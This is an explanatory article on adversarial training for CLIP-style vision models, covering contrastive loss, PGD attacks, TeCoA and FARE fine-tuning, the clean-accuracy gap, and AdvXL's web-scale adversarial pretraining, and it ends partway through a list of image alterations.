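# Adversarial pretraining of CLIP-style models from scratch on web-scale data

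## CLIP, adversarial training and the accuracy lost in fine-tuning

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021 to link images with text. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map pictures and sentences to vectors in one shared space. A photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" should end up close together. A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories using only the category names, without training on images labelled with those categories. Vision-language assistants such as LLaVA also use CLIP's image encoder to process images. The term "CLIP-style" includes the models of the same kind that many groups have since trained on other data.

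Like other image classifiers, these models will misclassify an image if someone with access to the network alters its pixels in ways too slight for a person to see. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which researchers alter images this way throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. This multiplies the computation needed for training, which is already large for a CLIP-style model, so most researchers take a finished model and briefly train it on attacked images (adversarial fine-tuning). The resulting model resists attacks but is less accurate on ordinary images, in some cases by 40 or 50 percentage points.

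Two projects, AdvXL in 2024 and ΔCLIP in 2025, trained the image encoder on attacked images from the first step, using about a billion image-text pairs. This takes a lot of compute, and how much it can help depends on why fine-tuned models lose accuracy.

### Training on pairs

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried to train a network to predict an image's caption word by word, but this was slow. They instead trained CLIP to predict only which caption belongs to which image, a much easier task.

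At each training step the model receives a batch of N images and their N texts. The image encoder turns image i into a vector and the text encoder does the same for text j. After scaling both vectors to length 1, their dot product $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity: 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. The batch holds N true pairs and N² − N false ones. The contrastive loss is

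$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the N texts as options. The second term uses each text as the question and the images as options. The temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the highest similarity. Radford and colleagues start it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but never let the similarities be multiplied by more than 100.

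For example, a batch might contain a photo of a dog and a photo of a pizza, each with its caption. The dog photo has similarity 0.3 with the dog caption and 0.1 with the pizza caption, while the pizza photo has 0.2 with the dog caption and 0.4 with its own. With τ set to 0.1 for easy arithmetic, dividing by τ gives scores of 3 and 1 for the dog photo, and 2 and 4 for the pizza photo. The dog photo's correct caption then gets probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88, which adds −log 0.88 = 0.127 to the loss. The pizza photo adds the same amount, since its two scores are also 2 apart. The loss also compares each caption with both photos. The dog caption has scores of 3 and 2 (probability 0.73, loss 0.313), and the pizza caption has 4 and 1 (probability 0.95, loss 0.049). The average of the four losses is 0.154. Training lowers it by raising the similarities of the matching pairs (0.3 and 0.4) and lowering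 those of the mismatched pairs (0.1 and 0.2). In actual training the batch holds 32,768 pairs, so each image is pushed away from 32,767 wrong captions.

### From captions to categories

A model that can match captions is already a classifier. For K categories, write a text $t_k$ for each, such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet.", and compute the K text vectors once. An image x then goes to the category whose text lies nearest:

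$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big),$$

where φ is the image encoder and ψ the text encoder. Accuracy under this rule, with no training on the task's own labels, is zero-shot accuracy. The wording of the texts matters a little. On ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points by using "A photo of a {label}." in place of the bare name, and another 3.5 by averaging the vectors of 80 different templates. Their best model reached 76.2% there. That equals the original ResNet-50, a well-known earlier network, which had 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photos to learn from.

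Once the text vectors are computed, they stay fixed, and the model acts as a linear classifier on top of the image encoder. An attacker who can change only the pixels can affect the output only through that encoder, so the two fine-tuning methods below retrain it and leave the text encoder unchanged.

### What counts as an attack

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, define an adversarial image in the same notation. For an image x of category y, it is any valid image z such that

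$$\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(\phi(z),\psi(t_k)\big)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The second condition is the threat model, the kind and size of alteration that the attacker may make. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of ε = 4/255 lets each one change by at most 4 steps. The attacker can change every value at once, and a 224 × 224-pixel image with three colour channels has about 150,000 of them, so small changes that push the image's vector in the same direction can add up to a large shift. The experiments in *Robust CLIP* use radii of 2/255, which the paper describes as completely imperceptible, and 4/255, which a user might notice on close inspection.

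OpenAI's CLIP has almost no resistance at either attack size. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked its ViT-L/14 version (a large vision transformer that splits images into squares of 14 × 14 pixels) on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. At 2/255, its robust accuracy, or accuracy on the attacked images, was 0.0% on 13 of the 14 datasets and 0.1% on the other. One of these datasets has only two categories, so random guessing would get about half right.

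Attackers find such images with the network's own gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at or near the original image and repeats one update K times:

$$z_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(z_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z L(z_t))\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the model's loss. The attack moves every value by a step α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings any value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit. PGD-10 repeats this for ten steps. With α = 1/255 and ε = 2/255, a value can reach the limit in two steps, and in the remaining eight it can change direction as the rest of the image changes.

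In the two-pair batch, suppose PGD lowers the dog photo's similarity to its own caption from 0.3 to 0.15 and raises its similarity to the pizza caption from 0.1 to 0.25. The photo is now closer to the pizza caption, so a zero-shot classifier using those two captions would label it a pizza. The contrastive loss for the batch rises from 0.154 to 0.654.

Robust accuracy is the share of images on which a particular attack failed. A better attack might have succeeded, so the figure is an upper bound on the model's real robustness. An attack with too few steps or a badly chosen step size makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein proposed two standard tools in 2020 to reduce that risk. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and it counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The first is APGD on the ordinary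 classification loss (cross-entropy). The second is APGD on the targeted DLR loss, which compares the correct category's score with that of a chosen wrong one and does not flatten out when the model is very confident. Schlarmann and colleagues ran only these two, at 100 steps each, on 1,000 images per dataset. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ΔCLIP, followed the same protocol, so neither group's zero-shot figures are results for the full AutoAttack.

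An attack on a zero-shot classifier depends on the particular texts that describe the classes. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) used PGD to lower the similarity between animal photos from ImageNet and their class texts, but some of the attacked photos no longer fooled CLIP when semantically richer scores replaced that simple similarity.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the training objective:

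$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big).$$

The inner maximisation finds, for each image, the permitted change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible. The outer minimisation then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that worst-case loss. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate it. Each weight update changes the network slightly and makes the old attacks out of date, so the attack has to run afresh on every batch.

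Adversarial training takes more compute because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so PGD-10 needs about eleven of these passes per image instead of one. Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more compute.

The objective does not specify the loss L. Adversarial pretraining uses the contrastive loss over web images and their captions. ΔCLIP takes this approach, updating only the image encoder's weights. The two fine-tuning methods use other losses and start from OpenAI's pretrained weights.

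### TeCoA: classify the attacked image

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. They take CLIP's zero-shot classifier for a labelled dataset and train it on attacked images, as one would train any classifier. For an attacked image z of category y the loss is

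$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(z,y)=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}},$$

written here, as in *Robust CLIP*, without a temperature. This is the image-to-text half of CLIP's own loss with one change: in place of the other captions in the batch, the wrong answers are now the other 999 ImageNet categories, and they never vary. Mao and colleagues report an average gain in robustness of more than 31 points over CLIP on ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

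The original TeCoA model was small by later standards, with a ViT-B/32 encoder. Its training used PGD-2, ten epochs (passes through the training images) and a radius of only 1/255. Most later comparisons use TeCoA models that Schlarmann and colleagues retrained on the larger ViT-L/14, with PGD-10, two epochs and a different optimiser (AdamW), at radii of 2/255 and 4/255.

Retraining by a rival team invites some suspicion, but *Robust CLIP* also compares its retrained TeCoA with the model Mao and colleagues released. On ViT-B/32 at radius 1/255, the retrained version reached 70.3% accuracy on unaltered ("clean") ImageNet images, against 54.6% for the released model. Under attack at 1/255, the figures were 53.2% and 35.8%. On the other datasets, the retrained version was about 3 points more accurate on clean images and about as accurate under attack at 1/255. The new settings therefore seem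 to help TeCoA, if anything, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adopted them for its own TeCoA baseline.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems in the loss itself. First, it uses only the texts of ImageNet's categories, so it doesn't constrain where an image's vector lies relative to any other text. Second, it uses cosines, which ignore a vector's length, so training can stretch or shrink the vectors arbitrarily. These changes in length don't affect zero-shot classification, which also uses cosines, but they do affect an assistant that takes in the raw vectors.

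### FARE: keep the attacked image where it was

Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), drops both the labels and the text encoder. It keeps a frozen copy of OpenAI's image encoder, $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}$, and trains a second copy φ on

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The attack searches for the altered image whose vector under the new encoder is farthest from the original CLIP's vector for the clean image, and training pulls that vector back. The attack's options include the unaltered image, so if the loss is small, the new encoder also gives clean images nearly the same vectors as the original.

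Staying close to the old vectors protects categories that FARE never trained on. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that, for any text t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2},\tfrac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\Big)\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2 .$$

If the original encoder's vector for an image has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, the image's similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1. This guarantee covers only images on which the original and fine-tuned encoders closely agree, and FARE trains for that agreement only on ImageNet photos.

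FARE uses the same training data and settings as the retrained TeCoA: ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, two epochs, and PGD-10 with a step size of 1/255. The papers mark the training radius with a superscript in units of 1/255, so FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 were trained at 4/255, and FARE-2 and TeCoA-2 at 2/255. The superscript does not indicate the attack strength at test time, and researchers routinely test all four models at both radii.

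Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP, and a rough count gives about the same figure. Two epochs of ImageNet come to about 2.6 million samples seen (training images, counting repeats), while CLIP's 32 epochs over 400 million pairs come to 12.8 billion. The ratio is 0.02%, and multiplying it by the eleven passes per image gives about 0.2%.

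### The accuracy that goes missing

Wang and colleagues tested all four models alongside the ViT-L/14 they started from. The table gives some of the results as percentages, with clean accuracy in the first four columns and robust accuracy at 4/255 in the last two.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Stanford Cars | ImageNet, attacked | Stanford Cars, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
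| OpenAI CLIP | 75.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 77.9 | 0 | 0 |
| FARE-2 | 74.5 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 70.5 | 17.4 | 5.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 35.7 | 6.5 |
| FARE-4 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 | 35.4 | 12.7 |
| TeCoA-4 | 74.9 | 19.8 | 39.6 | 37.8 | 42.5 | 8.5 |

(For OpenAI CLIP, Wang and colleagues attacked a version that takes 336-pixel images; Schlarmann and colleagues also found 0.0% for the 224-pixel one.)

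The clean gap is the clean accuracy that a robust model loses relative to a named non-robust one, here the original CLIP. On ImageNet, TeCoA-4 is within a point of CLIP, and TeCoA-2 is better than CLIP, as expected, since it trained on ImageNet's labels and CLIP did not. The losses are much larger on ImageNet-A and Stanford Cars. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ordinary ImageNet classifiers got them wrong, TeCoA-4 loses 51 points and FARE-4 loses 47. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell car models apart, TeCoA-4 loses 40 points and FARE-4 loses 14.

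ImageNet-A probably makes the typical gap look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues remark that OpenAI's private training data tends to favour its CLIP on that dataset, and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on other data, scores only 46.5% there. The fine-tuned models started from OpenAI's weights, so they did lose this accuracy, but a broader average is a better guide to the typical gap. Over the 13 datasets other than ImageNet in *Robust CLIP*, mean clean accuracy is 73.1% for the original CLIP, 67.0% for FARE-2, 61.1% for FARE-4, 60.0% for TeCoA-2 and 54.2% for TeCoA-4, so the fine-tuned models lose between about 6 and 19 points.

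### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the losses come from overfitting. ImageNet is small and uniform compared with CLIP's web training data, and they suggest that short, intense training on it fits the encoder to ImageNet and makes it worse on everything else. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial fine-tuning may make CLIP overfit. Their remedy, PMG-AFT, keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original model's, much as FARE does with the vectors.

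Several results in *Robust CLIP* fit this account. On clean ImageNet photos, TeCoA-4's vectors had moved from their original positions by a mean squared distance of 292.7, compared with 47.6 for FARE-4. TeCoA-4 also loses more accuracy on other datasets. The two models are almost equally robust on those datasets (31.9% and 32.4% on average at 4/255), but FARE-4 is 6.9 points more accurate on clean images, so at least 6.9 points of TeCoA-4's loss in clean accuracy were not necessary for its robustness.

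The encoders may overfit to both ImageNet's category names and its photographs. TeCoA, whose loss uses only ImageNet's names, does far worse than FARE on Stanford Cars, which has category names that ImageNet lacks. But unfamiliar names can't explain the accuracy drop of 47 to 51 points on ImageNet-A, because all of its categories are also in ImageNet. If overfitting caused this drop, the encoders must have overfitted to ImageNet's photographs as well, which FARE's loss doesn't prevent.

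The other explanation is an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Wang and colleagues refer to it as known when they discuss a smaller drop in one of their assistants, and Schlarmann and colleagues call the loss of clean performance a well-known drawback of adversarial training. For example, suppose two car models differ only in the shade of a grille, which has an average colour value of 125 in one and 131 in the other. An ordinary classifier can tell them apart with a threshold of 128. An attacker with a radius of 2/255 can bring the two shades to 127 and 129, which the threshold still separates. With 4/255, the attacker can bring them to 129 and 127, and the classifier misclassifies both. A classifier that has to be robust at 4/255 must therefore ignore the grille, so it loses information that would help it classify clean photos.

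On this view, a larger training radius should lower clean accuracy more, and it does. Going from 2/255 to 4/255 on the same training images lowers the mean on the 13 datasets by 5.9 points for FARE and 5.8 for TeCoA. But that isn't decisive either, since a stronger attack in training also moves the encoder further from its starting point (FARE-4's clean vectors have drifted more than FARE-2's), and the overfitting account attributes the lost accuracy to this drift. An experiment with the learning rate points towards overfitting, though not clearly. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained a smaller FARE-4 with a learning rate ten times higher, its clean accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, but its mean clean accuracy on the other datasets fell from 48.6% to 44.4%. Mean robust accuracy on those datasets rose only from 21.9% to 23.8% at 4/255 and slipped from 33.7% to 33.3% at 2/255.

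Fine-tuning experiments on ImageNet have trouble separating overfitting from an inherent trade-off because every change to the training alters both. Training from scratch on web data is a better test because the two explanations imply different results. If the cause is overfitting to ImageNet, an encoder trained on attacked images from a billion varied web pages has no narrow dataset to overfit, so its gap in clean accuracy should mostly vanish, on car models and odd photographs as much as on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on web image-text pairs should also help. This is the idea behind AdvFLYP, which *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as contrastive adversarial fine-tuning on such pairs. If the trade-off is inherent, more data will improve both robust and non-robust models, but some gap will remain. That gap should widen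 with the training radius and be largest where categories differ in faint detail.

The two causes may both contribute, in which case pretraining would close only part of the gap. Measuring the rest requires a non-robust baseline with the same architecture, image resolution and training data as the robust model. Wang and colleagues report that ΔCLIP is on par with OpenAI's CLIP on clean images, but ΔCLIP is a larger network, takes larger images and was trained on a different, bigger dataset. Any of these differences could make up for accuracy lost to adversarial training.

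## How AdvXL scaled adversarial training to a billion images

Before 2024, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers had about 200 million parameters (adjustable weights) and learned from the standard ImageNet dataset, ImageNet-1K. That year, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues used their method, AdvXL, to train a billion-parameter network on attacked images from a web dataset of about 1.3 billion. Two of the paper's four authors, Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie, later worked on ΔCLIP.

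The AdvXL paper tested whether robustness grows with model size and data, as ordinary accuracy does, and found that it grows substantially. The study was not designed to measure the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially and normally trained models, and its main results come from models whose final training stage used ImageNet labels.

### Captions as targets

An attack on an ordinary classifier raises the loss for the correct category, so adversarial training normally needs labelled images. Web images have captions instead. AdvXL takes a text encoder from CLIPA, a cheaper way of training CLIP that members of the same group published in 2023, and uses it to turn each caption into a vector. These vectors are the targets for an image encoder that starts without any pretrained weights. For a batch of N pairs $(x_i, t_i)$, the objective is

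$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(\{\phi_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\},\{\psi(t_i)\}\big),$$

where L is CLIP's contrastive loss and θ stands for the weights of the image encoder φ. The text encoder ψ stays frozen. In the earlier example, PGD pushed a dog photo's vector towards the pizza caption. AdvXL's update would pull it back towards the dog caption, while both caption vectors stayed where they were.

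TeCoA also trains an image encoder against fixed text vectors, but it uses only 1,000, one for each ImageNet category. AdvXL has a caption for every web image, so its image encoder must preserve many more distinctions under attack. AdvXL's text encoder comes from ordinary CLIPA training, so only the image encoder starts from scratch.

The size of the text encoder hardly affects the image encoder's accuracy or robustness. Wang, Li and colleagues trained the same image encoder, ViT-L/16, with a base, a large and a huge text encoder. After fine-tuning, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 80.5% or 80.6% in each case, and robust accuracy was 62.2% or 62.3%. On labelled datasets, AdvXL uses the ordinary classification loss and needs no text encoder.

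### Small images first

A vision transformer's computation grows with the number of patches in the image. In names such as ViT-B/16, the letter gives the model's size (B for base, L for large, H for huge, g for giant) and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. A 224 × 224 image makes 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, while a 112 × 112 copy makes only 49. AdvXL does most of its training on small copies and then switches to larger images for a short time. Its two largest models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, went through three stages:

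| Stage | Images | Samples seen | Image size | Patches | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | DataComp-1B, with captions | 5.12 billion | 84 × 84 | 36 | PGD-2 |
| Fine-tuning | ImageNet-1K, with labels | 38.4 million | 224 × 224 | 256 | PGD-3 |
| Final fine-tuning | ImageNet-1K, with labels | 6.4 million | 336 × 336 | 576 | PGD-3 |

DataComp-1B contains about 1.3 billion image-text pairs, which its creators filtered from 12.8 billion on the web. Pretraining made about four passes through it. The smaller models were pretrained on 112-pixel images with PGD-1, and most skipped the 336-pixel stage.

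Wang, Li and colleagues chose these settings by varying one at a time on ViT-B/16, the smallest model, with ImageNet-1K as the only training data. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-20 at 4/255. Pretraining at the full 224 pixels gave 75.5% clean and 54.5% robust accuracy. Pretraining at 112 pixels took a quarter of the compute and gave 73.0% and 52.5%. Removing three quarters of the patches in other ways did worse, with 70.6% and 49.3% for keeping one large block of the image and 67.3% and 46.5% for deleting patches at random. Shrinking the image probably works better because it preserves the whole scene.

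But shrinking the images to 96 pixels lowered the results to 70.0% and 49.9%. A 96-pixel image split into 16-pixel patches has 36 patches, the same number as the 84-pixel images with 14-pixel patches that the largest models used in pretraining. Those models may therefore also have lost some accuracy. They saw 20 times as many samples as ViT-B/16, which could have made up for the loss, but nobody has pretrained them on full-size images for comparison.

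The short fine-tuning stage added 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 13.2 points of robust accuracy to the model pretrained at 112 pixels, which had 68.5% and 39.3% without it. When Wang, Li and colleagues used the same compute for longer pretraining instead, the results were much worse. Most of the gain in robustness came from the larger images and extra training. Fine-tuning with PGD-1, the same weak attack used in pretraining, reached 50.6% robust accuracy, and switching to PGD-3 added the last 1.9 points.

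### Why a weak attack is enough at the start

Training against a one-step attack has a poor reputation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that it made models robust to single-step attacks. They also found "label leaking", in which a trained model does better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack uses the true label to compute its change to the image, and the model can learn to identify the label from the regular pattern that results. A different attack may still fool a model that has learned this pattern.

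One step is still a reasonable approximation to the inner maximisation. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels near an image x, then

$$L(x+\delta)=L(x)+\nabla L(x)\cdot\delta,$$

and the worst change within radius ε would be $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))$, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla L(x)\|_1$. PGD-1 with a step of 4/255 makes this change directly if it starts from the original image. Real networks are not linear, so the best direction for one colour value can reverse once the others have moved. PGD-1 can't respond to that. PGD-3 with the same step size can move a value up by 4, back to its starting point and then down by 4, which covers the whole permitted range.

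Wang, Li and colleagues varied the number of steps in each stage separately, again with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K:

| Pretraining attack | Fine-tuning attack | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | PGD-3 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| PGD-2 | PGD-3 | 72.1 | 52.6 |
| PGD-3 | PGD-3 | 71.8 | 52.5 |
| PGD-1 | PGD-2 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| PGD-1 | PGD-1 | 75.0 | 50.6 |

Using PGD-3 in pretraining doubles that stage's compute and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points without improving final robustness. Using a stronger attack in fine-tuning does help. It seems that long pretraining gives the encoder generally useful features, and that fine-tuning then determines how robust they are to a multi-step attack. The experiment doesn't test this mechanism directly and covers only the smallest model. Wang, Li and colleagues raised the pretraining attack to PGD-2 for ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14.

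Weak pretraining saves compute, but this approach depends on the fine-tuning that follows. After weak pretraining, the encoder's robustness is 39.3%, much lower than the finished classifier's. Anyone using a pretrained encoder directly, as in zero-shot classification, would have to get the missing robustness some other way.

In the fine-tuning rows, going from PGD-1 to PGD-3 lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.9 points. Both models were trained and tested on ImageNet, so overfitting to ImageNet can't easily explain the loss of clean accuracy. There seems to be a real but small trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

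### What size, data and time each added

After settling the recipe, Wang, Li and colleagues scaled up the model, the dataset and the number of samples, adding ImageNet-21K and LAION-400M. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images in 19,000 categories and includes ImageNet-1K, while LAION-400M has 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Every model in the table finished training on 38.4 million samples of ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels with PGD-3.

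| Model | Pretraining data | Pretraining samples | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 |
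| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Between the smallest model and the one in the last row, clean accuracy rises by 10.3 points and robust accuracy by 15.7. Some of the steps in between change only one factor. Replacing ViT-B/16 with the larger ViT-L/16 adds 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 2.2 points of robust accuracy. (Wang, Li and colleagues write 1.8 for both, but their robustness figures differ by 2.2.) Training ViT-L/16 on ten times as many different images, for the same number of samples, adds 1.0 and 1.4 points. Training it on those images about three times as long adds another 1.4 and 2.2.

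Each of the remaining steps changes several things at once, and no row in the table separates their effects. Going from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 on ImageNet-21K adds 1.8 points of clean and 2.2 points of robust accuracy, but the ViT-H/14 run also uses smaller patches, smaller pretraining images and a stronger pretraining attack. Moving from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B adds 4.3 points of clean accuracy and 7.7 points of robust accuracy, about half of the total gain in robustness. That move brings 100 times as many different images, 6.5 times as many samples, and captions instead of labels.

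The gains from larger models, more data and longer training also depend on one another. ViT-H/14 is only 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L/16 when both are trained on ImageNet-1K, but 2.2 points more robust when they are trained on ImageNet-21K. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that larger models need more data to benefit from their size, as researchers had already found for language models. They also report diminishing returns from longer training on ImageNet-1K alone, which suggests that the long web-scale schedules help only because the images are so varied. With 5.12 billion samples, they still saw no sign that robustness had levelled off.

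Scale also changed which architecture was best. At base size on ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, beat the vision transformer, with 54.2% robust accuracy against 52.5%. At large size, with LAION-400M, the transformer led 62.2% to 58.5%. Swin, another transformer and the previous record holder, was incompatible with the training recipe because it compares patches within 7 × 7 windows, and a 112-pixel image leaves only a 3 × 3 grid at its last stage.

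### Results under AutoAttack

For their final results, Wang, Li and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images. Besides the two versions of APGD, AutoAttack includes FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and changes random squares of the image. The table shows their results for AdvXL and the strongest earlier models.

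| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.9 | 59.6 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem, 224 pixels | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem, 320 pixels | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

ViT-g/14's robust accuracy at 4/255 is 11.4 points higher than Swin-L's, with about 12 times the training compute. With 5,000 images, the standard error on an accuracy of 71.0% is about 0.6 points, so chance can't explain that gap. The 1.2-point gap between the two AdvXL models is less certain. The larger model has no advantage on clean images.

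The ℓ2 and ℓ1 columns show accuracy under two kinds of attack that AdvXL never trained on. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Neither sets a separate limit on each value, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few places. An ℓ1 budget of 75 can turn 25 black pixels completely white. ViT-g/14 beats the best earlier ℓ∞-trained model by 14.2 points in ℓ2 and 12.9 in ℓ1, but it still loses almost half of its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack.

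Image size has a large effect on these two columns. The ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem (a few extra convolutional layers at its input) comes from Singh, Croce and Hein's *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. Testing that network at 320 pixels, without further training, raises its ℓ2 robustness by 9.2 points and its ℓ1 robustness by 11.6, but its ℓ∞ robustness by only 1.7. This is probably because the 320-pixel image has about twice as many colour values, and a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget is spread across all of them, while the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately and doesn't become tighter. AdvXL's last stage uses 336 pixels, so the 320-pixel row is the fairer comparison, and Wang, Li and colleagues calculate their margins from it.

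These figures would put AdvXL far ahead on *RobustBench*, the public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) set up to compare defences under AutoAttack. But AdvXL is missing from RobustBench's list of downloadable ImageNet models. In the March 2025 version, a Swin-L trained with a method called MIMIR leads at 4/255 with 59.68%, and the Swin-L that AdvXL beat is second with 59.56%. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still listed that version as the latest in August 2025.

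AdvXL's absence from the list isn't evidence against it. The list leaves out a few models that are in the full ranking, some because their authors prefer that. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or hide their gradients, but AdvXL is a plain vision transformer, which does neither. Anyone can check the result with both sets of weights and the evaluation scripts in the project's repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), but the 71.0% is still the developers' own measurement.

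### What the ImageNet figures leave open

The repository lists the training data of both models as DataComp-1B plus ImageNet-1K. The second part is less than 1% of the samples, but it turns the encoder into a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The 83.9% is therefore the accuracy of a model that trained on labelled examples of the test's own categories, and it isn't comparable with the 76.2% that OpenAI's best CLIP model reached from category names alone. (The encoder has zero-shot abilities after pretraining, but these figures don't measure them.)

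TeCoA-4 also trained on ImageNet's labels, but its robust accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius is only 42.5%. Web pretraining explains only part of AdvXL's lead over TeCoA-4, because Swin-L reached 59.6% without web images. It trained on ImageNet for 384 million samples, compared with about 2.6 million for TeCoA-4. Comparing two ViT-H/14 models, one pretrained on ImageNet-1K and the other on DataComp-1B, gives a closer estimate of what the web data added. The DataComp-1B model is 6.8 points more accurate on clean images and 13.3 points more accurate under PGD-20, although it also trained for much longer.

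Neither comparison measures the clean gap, because Wang, Li and colleagues did not train a ViT-g/14 with the same DataComp-1B pretraining and ImageNet fine-tuning but without attacks in either stage. They also tested only on ImageNet, not on datasets such as ImageNet-A and Stanford Cars, where the fine-tuned CLIP models lost the most accuracy. AdvXL's rising clean accuracy is compatible with both explanations for those losses, overfitting and an inherent trade-off.

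### More data without adversarial training

AdvXL combines adversarial training with a huge dataset, so it is natural to ask how much robustness the data would bring on its own. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models that had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They included ordinary classifiers, CLIP-style models and models such as DINOv2, which learn from images without labels or captions. All of them classified ImageNet photos under six kinds of alteration:

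- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- geometric shapes laid over the photo, in the style of a CAPTCHA
- a more varied set of such overlays
- manipulations with objects from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes
- corruptions such as those in the ImageNet-C test set
- artistic renditions of the categories, from ImageNet-R

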